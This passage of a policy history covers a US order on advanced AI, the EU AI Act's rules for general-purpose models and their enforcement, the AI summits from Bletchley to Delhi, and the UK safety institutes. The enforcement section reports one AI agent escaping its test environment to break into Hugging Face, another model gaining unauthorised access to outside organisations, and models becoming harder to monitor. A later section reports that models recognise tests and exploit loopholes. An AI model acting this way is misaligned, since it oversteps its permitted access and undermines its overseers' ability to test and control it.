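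Several of the new order's ideas are nevertheless familiar. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. Government examination before release is a voluntary, narrower version of Alstott's third recommendation. The order also creates a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share information about software flaws, which partly matches his fourth. Early access for trusted partners resembles Anthropic's release of Mythos two months earlier. There is no evidence that RAND helped write the new order, and the alarm over Mythos may be enough to explain it. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) suggests a more direct link to Biden's policy, in that the new assessments may build on the work of the federal testing body that began under him.

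The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stayed out, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if 30 days was too short. It also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argued that this sudden intervention showed the government might not wait for its own testing window. A company deciding whether to volunteer a model therefore has to consider that officials might restrict it anyway.

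Outsiders are still proposing measures that Biden's reporting rules left out. One project described in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) proposes to strengthen Trump's order with independent assessment of frontier models and published criteria for choosing trusted partners.

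## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

Unlike President Biden's order, the European Union's rules for general-purpose models are statutory and still in force. People often credit them to ChatGPT, and enough of the EU's drafting history is public to check that claim.

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The Council, where ministers from the member states sit, and the elected Parliament each adopt a position on the proposal. All three then negotiate a common text in meetings called trilogues. Member states take six-month turns holding the Council's presidency, and Slovenia, France, Czechia and Spain each held it at an important stage of the AI Act.

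### A law about uses

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 followed European product safety law, which places duties on manufacturers according to what their products are for. A program for screening job applicants would count as high-risk and face strict requirements, while a spam filter would face almost none. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) notes that the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk.

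Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace this design to a February 2020 white paper in which the Commission judged risk by sector and intended use. They argue that policymakers at the time pictured AI as statistical software whose harms came mostly from bad data. Scandals of the previous decade had encouraged that picture, including one over COMPAS, a program American courts used to predict reoffending, which journalists found to be biased against Black defendants. In 2018 the Commission had defined AI as systems that act with some autonomy to achieve goals, but by 2021 its definition covered software that produces outputs for objectives set by people.

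A language model has no single intended purpose. OpenAI's GPT-3, released ten months before the Commission's proposal, could summarise a contract or write an advertisement. Under the proposal, a small firm that built a recruitment tool on GPT-3 would have had to meet the high-risk requirements because it gave the tool its purpose, although it had not trained the model and could not inspect it. OpenAI would have had only a general duty to cooperate "as appropriate". Kutterer explains that the Commission had narrow models in mind, such as image classifiers, and expected the maker of a high-risk system to obtain the information it needed from its suppliers.

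### The drafts before ChatGPT

The Future of Life Institute and others raised the problem in the public consultation of August 2021, and governments took it up within three months. Uuk calls the Slovenian presidency's text of November 2021 the earliest hint that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, whereas Kutterer writes that the Slovenians explicitly excluded such systems. Both can be right, because a law has to identify a category to exempt it. The text is evidence that governments had noticed the problem, but the exemption would have left developers of general-purpose models with no new duties.

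France reversed the approach in its consolidated draft of June 2022, which added a separate title on general-purpose systems and applied some of the high-risk duties to their providers if the systems had high-risk uses. The Council position adopted under the Czech presidency on 6 December 2022 kept the French approach but left the details to a later implementing act, because member states increasingly disagreed about them. According to Kutterer, a provider could escape the duties simply by banning high-risk uses in its terms of service.

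| Date | Text | What it would have required of the developer of a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | Cooperation, as appropriate, with companies building on the model |
| November 2021 | Slovenian presidency's draft | Nothing, because it excluded general-purpose systems |
| June 2022 | French presidency's draft | Some high-risk duties, if the system had high-risk uses |
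| December 2022 | Council position | The same approach, with details to follow |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Risk reduction for every foundation model, and extra duties for generative ones |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Documentation and copyright duties for all models, and risk duties for the most capable |

Ministers adopted the Council position six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, too soon for 27 governments to have drafted and agreed a new legal text. Kutterer dates the document to 22 November, eight days before the release. This timing rules out the simplest account of ChatGPT's influence, given by Boine and Rolnick, that policymakers realised after the release that the Act had a significant gap and then decided to add provisions. Boine and Rolnick's own comparison of definitions shows that the Council's December 2022 text already mentioned "generative AI systems".

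### Parliament's rules for foundation models

Parliament was slower than the Council, so it was still writing its position when ChatGPT became famous. The position it adopted on 14 June 2023 included new duties for providers of foundation models. Researchers at Stanford University had coined that term in 2021 for models that others can adapt to many tasks.

Providers would have had to design and test every such model to limit foreseeable harm to health, safety, basic rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment. They would have had to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not remove. Providers of generative models would also have had to disclose that AI had produced the content, design the model not to generate illegal material, and publish a summary of the copyrighted data used in training.

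These duties applied however the model was later used, so a provider could no longer avoid them through its terms of service. This was the main break with the Commission's draft and the Council's position. But Parliament put the rules in the part of the law on high-risk uses, where, as Kutterer notes, they fitted badly. The rules also covered every foundation model, however weak.

### Lobbying and the November dispute

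Companies had also begun lobbying on this question before ChatGPT. In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, which *Time* magazine made public the following June. After Parliament's vote, more than 150 executives from companies such as Renault and Heineken signed an open letter warning that the draft would damage Europe's competitiveness. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, campaigned for requirements for the models themselves. Uuk, who wrote one of the main histories of the law, took part in that campaign as the institute's head of European policy.

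By late October 2023 negotiators under the Spanish presidency seemed close to accepting a tiered approach, with some duties for all models and heavier ones for the most powerful. France, Germany and Italy then objected, arguing in a joint paper that Reuters reported on 18 November that the Act should regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself. For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, a public body could check them, and there would be no penalties at first.

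Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had opposed binding rules on models. Mistral's co-founders included Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022. The two companies' lobbying probably influenced the EU's two largest member states, though those governments also had their own interest in domestic competitors to American companies.

The three governments had a serious argument for regulating the uses of a language model instead of the model itself. Most uses are harmless, and a rule that applies before anyone has chosen a use may burden a developer for dangers that never arise. The Commission had also built the original law on this principle. The reply is that some dangers do not depend on the sector where someone deploys a model. A model that can help an amateur plan a cyberattack is dangerous even if no hospital or employer ever uses it. The recruitment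 firm in the earlier example also cannot correct a fault introduced during training. Kutterer adds that duties on a few model providers benefit everyone who builds on their products, and concludes that the final rules extended the Act's risk-based approach without abandoning it.

### The two tiers

Negotiators settled the matter in the political agreement of 8 December. The duties are binding and the Commission can fine companies that break them, so the three governments did not get pure self-regulation. But the risk-reduction duties that Parliament had wanted for every foundation model do not apply to providers of ordinary models, and a code became the main way to show compliance.

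| Type of model | What its provider must do |
|---|---|
| Any general-purpose model | Keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation; give companies building on the model the information they need; adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law; publish a summary of the training content |
| Free and open-source model without systemic risk | Only the copyright policy and the training summary |
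| Any model with systemic risk, open or closed | All the duties in the first row, plus evaluation and adversarial testing, assessment and reduction of systemic risks, reports of serious incidents, and protection of the model and its physical infrastructure against attack |

A model enters the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Negotiators chose that threshold late, from proposals ranging from 10^21 to 10^26. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold based on other signs of impact, such as the number of business users, and it can change the criteria as technology develops.

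Kutterer points out that the definition of systemic risk is close to circular. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, but most of the risks that OpenAI listed for GPT-4 had already been found in smaller models. On a literal reading, biased output might not qualify however widely it spread. The European Commission has since taken a broader view. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation.

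### Where the design came from

None of the drafts before ChatGPT contained the two tiers. Kutterer identifies the precedent for them as the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms of 19 October 2022. That law places basic duties on all platforms and requires the largest to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The AI Act's upper tier has the same structure and uses the same term. A provider's right to argue that its model does not belong in that tier resembles a procedure in the Digital Markets Act, a competition law of September 2022. The Commission had proposed both laws and guided the AI negotiations, so it is the most likely to have introduced these ideas, but its proposals to the negotiators were not public when Kutterer wrote.

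Another part seems to have come from abroad. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the law, refers to international concern about models that lower the barriers to making weapons, strengthen cyberattacks, interfere with physical systems, or copy themselves. The commitments AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 contain nearly the same list. It could plausibly have reached the EU text through the G7 code of October, which drew on those commitments.

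The upper tier therefore dates from the 2023 window, but it combines older legal mechanisms with an American list of dangers. This helps to explain how negotiators could agree on it within months. The EU had just devised a way to regulate a few very large companies more strictly than the rest when it wrote its rules for platforms, so negotiators did not have to invent one.

Without ChatGPT, the EU would probably still have adopted some rules for general-purpose AI, since the Council had already agreed to them. Those rules might well have remained an extension of the high-risk duties, with the details postponed and the duties easy to avoid. The duties on models regardless of use, the systemic-risk tier, the code of practice and the AI Office, a new Commission body to supervise the models, all came after ChatGPT's release. Uuk similarly writes that the urgency ChatGPT created shaped Parliament's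 position. The dates are consistent with this, but how far Parliament would have gone anyway can't be determined from them, since it had known about the gap since 2021 and had not yet taken a position when ChatGPT was released.

### The code of practice

The Act states its duties for models in general terms and does not specify, for example, how thoroughly a provider must test for cyberattack capabilities. Legislators left such details to a code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply until formal European standards exist. If the provider of a systemic-risk model does not follow the code, it must show the Commission that it has another way of meeting the duties.

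The AI Office convened the drafting, and nearly a thousand stakeholders took part. The office published the finished code on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, confirmed that following it was an adequate way to comply. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies to systemic-risk models and draws on companies' scaling policies.

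More than 20 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the code of practice by July 2026, according to Uuk. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta must still meet all its duties under the Act by other means, and xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright.

This arrangement resembles what France, Germany and Italy asked for in 2023, but a company that leaves the code still has legal duties. Officials can update their expectations without amending the law. The disadvantage is that a voluntary document the companies helped draft largely determines what the binding duties mean in practice.

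### A year without enforcement

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the interim, it planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*). That plan seems to have achieved little, since the panel first met only shortly before that year ended.

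This Scientific Panel advises on which models pose systemic risks and how to test them. Its 60 members include Yoshua Bengio, who helped to write the code, and Markus Anderljung, the first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*. Their appointment shows that people who prepare proposals can also influence policy by helping to apply a law years after its adoption.

The AI Office alone enforces the rules for models, and its size is a concern because the companies it supervises each employ thousands of people. Uuk reports that the office had more than 125 employees in total in July 2026, but Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted only 36 in the unit that evaluates models. Agence Europe gave a similar figure, 40 people working on AI safety out of a staff of 140.

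In 2026 the EU revised the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify its digital laws. The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as machinery, and banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. It did not delay enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, which began on 2 August 2026, though providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The general-purpose rules, which negotiators added in 2023, are therefore in force, while the high-risk duties, which the Commission had worked on longest, do not yet apply.

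### The first enforcement cases

The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model and order its provider to reduce a risk. If that fails, it can restrict the model or remove it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Officials had two incidents from that summer to investigate. An OpenAI agent, a model working through a task by itself, escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post and urged the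 AI Office to use its powers more actively.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. His firm represents model providers in the EU, and he describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

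Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the European Commission's questions to AI developers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. Many developers had published only a sketchy summary of their training data, or none. If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine.

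Officials also began to speak more sharply. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. The same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient.

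In November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked the two companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Several organisations, including The Future Society, a non-profit, urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They warned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check the companies' compute figures and test results.

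The Act may not cover these incidents at all. Lawyers quoted in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) argue that its research exemption applies to testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape during a test. The difficulty arises because the Act is based on product safety law, which mainly concerns goods already on the market. Legislators in 2023 removed the need for an intended use, but a model can now cause damage before it becomes a product.

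The Commission seems to take a wider view of its powers, since it asked whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape. It may also matter whether the models were already on sale in Europe, which the Commission would not discuss in September. By 6 December officials were assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open before the end of the month. A company facing a fine of up to 3% of its yearly sales would have a strong reason to ask the EU's courts how far the research exemption extends.

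## The Bletchley summit and Declaration

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at Bletchley Park in England. It has no legal force and is much looser than the rules for general-purpose models that EU negotiators settled five weeks later. It is notable mainly because the United States and China both signed it.

### A date before an agenda

The UK government announced the summit on 7 June, before a White House meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and President Biden. The stated aim was for governments, developers and academics to agree on ways to assess and track the most serious dangers of AI. Sunak appointed Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a former G7 negotiator, to organise it. Bletchley Park announced that the two would spend the next three months bringing countries and experts together.

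In ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, an interview after the summit, Clifford said he had worked on it for only ten weeks, plus a two-week handover. He said Sunak believed there was "a limited window of time to act" and that Britain was nimble enough to use it. Sunak had recognised a policy window and announced the summit before he had a proposal to put forward. Specialists then offered him proposals, and *On the UK Summit*, a blogger's review, points to one dated 10 July from Lennart Heim, the researcher on compute thresholds.

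By September the aims were more modest. The first of the UK government's five objectives was a shared understanding of the risks and of the need for action. The others concerned future cooperation, measures for individual organisations, joint research and the benefits of safe AI. An introduction published that month, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), limited the agenda to frontier AI and a few specialised systems with dangerous abilities. It also limited the risks to misuse, such as help with a biological attack or cyberattack, and loss of human control over advanced systems. The government left bias, misinformation and job losses to national policy and existing international forums, and capped attendance at around 100.

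Shortly before the summit, the government published a discussion paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023). Its reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, whose organisation had tested GPT-4 and helped devise scaling policies. Although they only commented on the paper, their involvement shows that people behind the year's testing proposals could reach the officials preparing the summit.

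### Getting China to sign

The government invited China during a row over an alleged spy in the British Parliament. Downing Street insisted that Britain "must be in the room" with Beijing, according to LBC's *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw the invitation. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* quotes her letter, which said Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control". Sunak replied that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023).

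China accepted its invitation, but its attendance remained uncertain. In October the United States tightened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, and a day later President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed such barriers. A week before the summit, Sunak could not promise with "100% certainty" that Chinese officials would attend (LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023)).

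Clifford had gone to Beijing to prepare for the summit and found it "pushing on an open door". At the Beijing Academy of AI, researchers presented a list of risks similar to those discussed in the West, including self-replicating models and weapons of mass destruction. He did not know how far one side had influenced the other. He thought China was willing partly because it felt far behind, when the chip controls seemed to be working. Its confidence recovered within months, and he doubted that it would have signed even this text by the following May. Clifford had an interest in presenting the summit as well timed, but his account also makes its success look more fragile.

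The narrow agenda probably helped too. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* says that delegates discussed cyberattacks by non-state groups only, although many American security specialists worried most about China.

On the second day, ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies backed a statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), supporting cooperation between governments and developers on testing. China did not back it. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* later revealed that China's vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended that day's leaders' meeting, although Britain had left him out of the group photograph. The Chinese ministry declined to explain why it had not backed the testing plan.

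This resembles Johnston's finding that China mostly joined the arms control agreements that restricted it least. But Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said some sessions were for "like-minded countries", so China may never have had a serious offer to join.

### What the signatories agreed

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments agreed that frontier AI poses particular risks, whether people misuse it or it fails to follow human intentions. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse. They accepted a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" and said this was partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do. They did not mention human extinction, the subject of the researchers' warning in May. They also called bias, privacy and fairness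 "critically important" issues, although the organisers had left them off the agenda.

The signatories gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of frontier systems, which developers were to meet through testing, evaluations and other suitable measures. Governments would "encourage" developers to be as open as the context allowed about how they planned to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. The Declaration did not require companies to publish test results or governments to check them, and it set no consequences for failing a test.

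The governments themselves agreed mainly to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own risk-based policies, which could differ according to national circumstances and law. The EU, China and the United States could therefore all sign without changing what they were doing. The signatories also promised to support an international network of safety research and to meet again in 2024. New Zealand joined them in October 2024.

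### Old principles, new risks and an improvised guest list

Much of the Declaration's general language is older than ChatGPT. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles under headings that included inclusive growth and sustainable development, fairness, transparency and explainability, and accountability. All of these terms reappear in the Declaration. They were standard in diplomacy by 2023, so the overlap shows that governments were reusing accepted phrases, but not who supplied them.

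The definition of frontier AI is easier to trace. The Declaration describes models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today’s most advanced models", the same words the UK government used in its September introduction. The government acknowledged there that it had built on definitions already used by companies and civil society. One likely source is the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body founded in July, which had defined frontier models as ones that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Both definitions also include the phrase "a wide variety of tasks". The British version added models that only match the most advanced ones, which closed a gap that critics had found in the White House commitments.

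The Declaration divides risk into misuse and loss of control, following the scheme that Shevlane and colleagues published in May. Older work on AI risk made the same distinction, so the similarity is weaker evidence of a direct source. China may have influenced the passages on developing countries. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), the Chinese delegation called for those countries to have a greater say, though India, Kenya and Nigeria also had reason to want this.

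On 17 April 2023, seven weeks before Britain announced its summit, members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act published an open letter urging President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, to convene a global summit on very powerful AI. The earlier date alone does not show that Sunak took the idea from them. The guest list looks improvised, since it did not match the membership of any existing group. CSIS counts nine countries at Bletchley, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body founded in 2020. The promise of further summits was also new, and South Korea and France agreed to host the next two.

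### A scientific report on the climate model

At Bletchley, governments also agreed to support a report on what researchers knew about frontier AI, and Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it. Under the terms in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), his team would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. Representatives of participating countries would advise it, and British officials would provide the secretariat.

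*Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (Gill, 2023) describes the advisory panel as modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The comparison dates back at least to 2018, when Canada and France announced a similar panel for AI, which became the Global Partnership. The concept was therefore prepared in advance, but the focus on frontier risks came from the summit.

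Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, and a full climate assessment takes years. Bengio's AI report is under its writers' complete control, and national nominees give only technical feedback. This makes it quicker to produce and harder for a government to weaken. But governments have not accepted its findings as their own, so they can ignore it more easily.

Bengio had signed both the pause letter and the extinction warning, which could have made the report look like advocacy. But he recruited people who disagree with him. The 2026 edition's contributors include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, two well-known critics of exaggerated claims about AI.

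The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, now called the International AI Safety Report, appeared in an interim version in May 2024 and in full in January 2025. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), was published in February 2026. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on risks from frontier AI, which brought it closer to the original commission. It found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often recognised tests and exploited loopholes in them.

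More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated advisers for the second edition. The United States had been represented on the panel for the first edition but declined to back the second.

The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI, with 40 members and Bengio as one of two chairs. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the central problem in the panel's first report, published in July, is that policymakers need evidence but may be too late to act by the time it is clear. Bengio and colleagues had called this the "evidence dilemma" five months earlier, and he is an obvious person to have brought the idea to the UN panel.

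### Was agreement enough?

Before the summit began, critics called for its agenda to extend beyond frontier AI, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported. Vice President Kamala Harris made the same point more diplomatically in a speech at the American embassy on the opening day. If a faulty algorithm removes an elderly man from his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

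Most of the civil society groups in town met at the British Library because the organisers had not invited them to Bletchley. CSIS describes a widespread suspicion among such groups that powerful companies had taken over the subject of safety. The government argued in its defence that other forums already dealt with bias and jobs, but that does not explain why company heads got seats and most of these groups did not.

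The other main complaint was that the Declaration required nothing. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* took it as a bad sign that a speaker was still calling for a shared network of safety bodies after governments had signed. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Clifford, suggested that Bletchley had been the easy case, since agreeing limits on a new technology is much harder than calling it important. Clifford largely agreed, and said the organisers had always expected the worldwide agreement to be thin and had also pursued closer cooperation among Western governments.

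The strongest defence of the summit rests on who attended. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) notes that headlines treated a joint declaration by China, the EU and the United States as a remarkable feat. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, conceded in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the texts were thin and that the event was "more a conference than a summit". But he argued that global rules would mean little without China, and that the realistic alternative was no meeting. He also thought regular summits would give officials and companies deadlines to work towards.

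Martin's point about deadlines has held up much better than the hope of continued agreement on risk. The Seoul summit gave companies a deadline for agreeing on their safety commitments, and the scientific report has appeared before each major meeting.

### From safety to impact

| Summit | Official name | Who signed the main texts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
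| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Signed both | Signed neither |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | About 60 countries and organisations | Refused | Signed |
| Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | 89 signatories | Signed | Signed |

Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit together. Leaders signed *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), whose full title added two aims to safety, calling for "safe, innovative and inclusive AI". The ten countries that signed with the EU were the same ten that had backed testing on the second day at Bletchley. Clifford's closer Western group, which included Japan, South Korea and Singapore, had stayed together, but China had dropped out of the wider agreement.

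The main text in Paris was a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China signed and the United States and Britain refused to sign. Rachovitsa, in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, treats Britain's refusal as part of a turn away from safety to match American priorities. But the British government said at the time that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The statement was mostly about subjects other than safety, so refusing it is weak evidence of indifference to safety. Britain's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute and narrow its work to security is better evidence for Rachovitsa's view.

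The Delhi summit drew the largest number of signatories. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found only voluntary initiatives in its declaration, with no concrete commitments. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), the summit's organising theme changed from safety to the spread of AI and its use for development. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit raises India's profile in global AI landscape* (2026) reports that the organisers renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" and that the final text left out "inclusivity". Brookings interprets the American signature as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global governance.

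*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler et al., 2026) describes growing international engagement at the Paris and Delhi summits. That is a gain for countries that Bletchley left out, many of which have more immediate reasons to care about access to AI than about a handful of frontier models. But the later summits won this wider support while asking for less on safety. Bletchley's signatories had at least agreed on a specific danger and on who was chiefly responsible for preventing it.

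The next summit, titled "Bridging Innovation and Trust", will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists safe use among the Swiss government's aims. The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, in charge of shaping the summit. The United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028.

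## The new AI safety institutes

In the week of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that would test advanced models and study their risks. Until then, governments had relied on what developers, and the few outsiders they invited in, chose to report. The British institute grew out of a taskforce created in April 2023. Leading companies had also promised to let British officials test models before release, a promise no other government had.

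### Monitoring AI before ChatGPT

Fifteen months before ChatGPT's release, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments measure AI routinely, as they do inflation. Facial recognition and deepfakes had caught officials by surprise, although researchers had worked on the underlying technology for over a decade. The paper suggested testing products already on the market for bias, reliability and dangerous uses, and tracking research through publications, standard tests and the compute used for each result. Together, these measurements could provide early warning. One of the paper's main examples was NIST, the US standards agency, which in 2019 had tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that they performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others.

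Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do the central work themselves, so that officials would learn to analyse AI and could advise other departments. Otherwise, they predicted, companies would pay for measurement that suited their interests, and governments, caught by surprise, would pass hurried and ill-informed laws. Some of these ideas reappear in the British institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department described the institute's mission as minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI, and expected the institute's tests to provide early warning of the worst risks.

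The proposal may also have reached ministers through Matt Clifford. Whittlestone and Clark thanked him for discussing the paper with them or commenting on drafts, and he interviewed them about it before he organised the Bletchley summit. That is a better link than most ideas of 2023 have. But the shared phrases are common, and an idea this general could have reached ministers in many ways.

The paper also did not propose the access to unreleased models that made the institutes useful. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark wrote that governments should see only what an ordinary customer could see, and that they were not advocating "privileged access to internal IP". They allowed for some sharing of confidential information about security threats between companies and governments. But most of their suggested pilot projects concerned datasets, research output, jobs and the spread of AI through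 the economy, and none involved testing an unreleased model. The idea of a government measurement body had therefore been prepared in advance, but not the design that Britain adopted.

The broader kind of monitoring still had supporters in July 2023, when the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) considered how the British government could watch developments across the whole field and what individual regulators could contribute. The government instead concentrated on a handful of frontier models.

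### An investor's essay and a laboratory called Sentinel

In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, who had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups and owned a small stake in Anthropic, published a newspaper essay warning that a few companies were racing towards "God-like AI" without oversight. He imagined a highly secure facility called the Island, where experts could try to build such systems. Building them anywhere else would be illegal, and nobody could sell one until its makers had proved it safe. He cited CERN, the European physics laboratory that governments run jointly, as a precedent. He also urged governments to control access to advanced chips before the end of the year.

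In his essay, Hogarth wanted officials to question company heads under oath and demand a full record of the problems their tests had found, but he did not propose a government testing body. In June the government made him chair of its AI taskforce. It acted on his concern and used his industry contacts but did not adopt his plan, so the essay is better evidence of how he got the job than of where the institute's design came from.

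A fuller plan appeared on 13 June under the names of Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader. *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), a report from Blair's policy institute, called for a national laboratory provisionally named Sentinel. The laboratory would examine the strongest existing models for danger, work out how to contain them, and look for new kinds of AI that people could understand and control more easily. It would keep some tests secret so that developers could not train models to pass them. It might also judge when superintelligent systems were likely to be no more than two years away and help coordinate a slowdown.

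Blair and Hague regarded regulation of AI as an unsolved research problem, so they wanted one organisation, Sentinel, to both do research and advise regulators. They would have funded it partly by redirecting AI funding from the Alan Turing Institute, which in their view had failed to keep Britain at the cutting edge. They set several "red lines" on money, freedom of action, technical leadership and information security, and expected Sentinel to fail if the government crossed them.

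### The Vaccine Taskforce as a template

The dates are evidence against Sentinel being the source of what Britain built. Rishi Sunak's government had launched the Foundation Model Taskforce in April, with £100 million. Sunak had obtained the companies' promise of access in May and announced it on 12 June, the day before Blair and Hague published their report.

Blair and Hague themselves wrote that the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that bought Covid-19 vaccines for Britain, inspired the government's choice of organisational form, and TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) agrees. The taskforce had shown that a small team could work quickly and closely with private companies amid great uncertainty. Officials facing another fast-moving technical problem therefore had a recent success to copy and did not need a think tank to suggest it.

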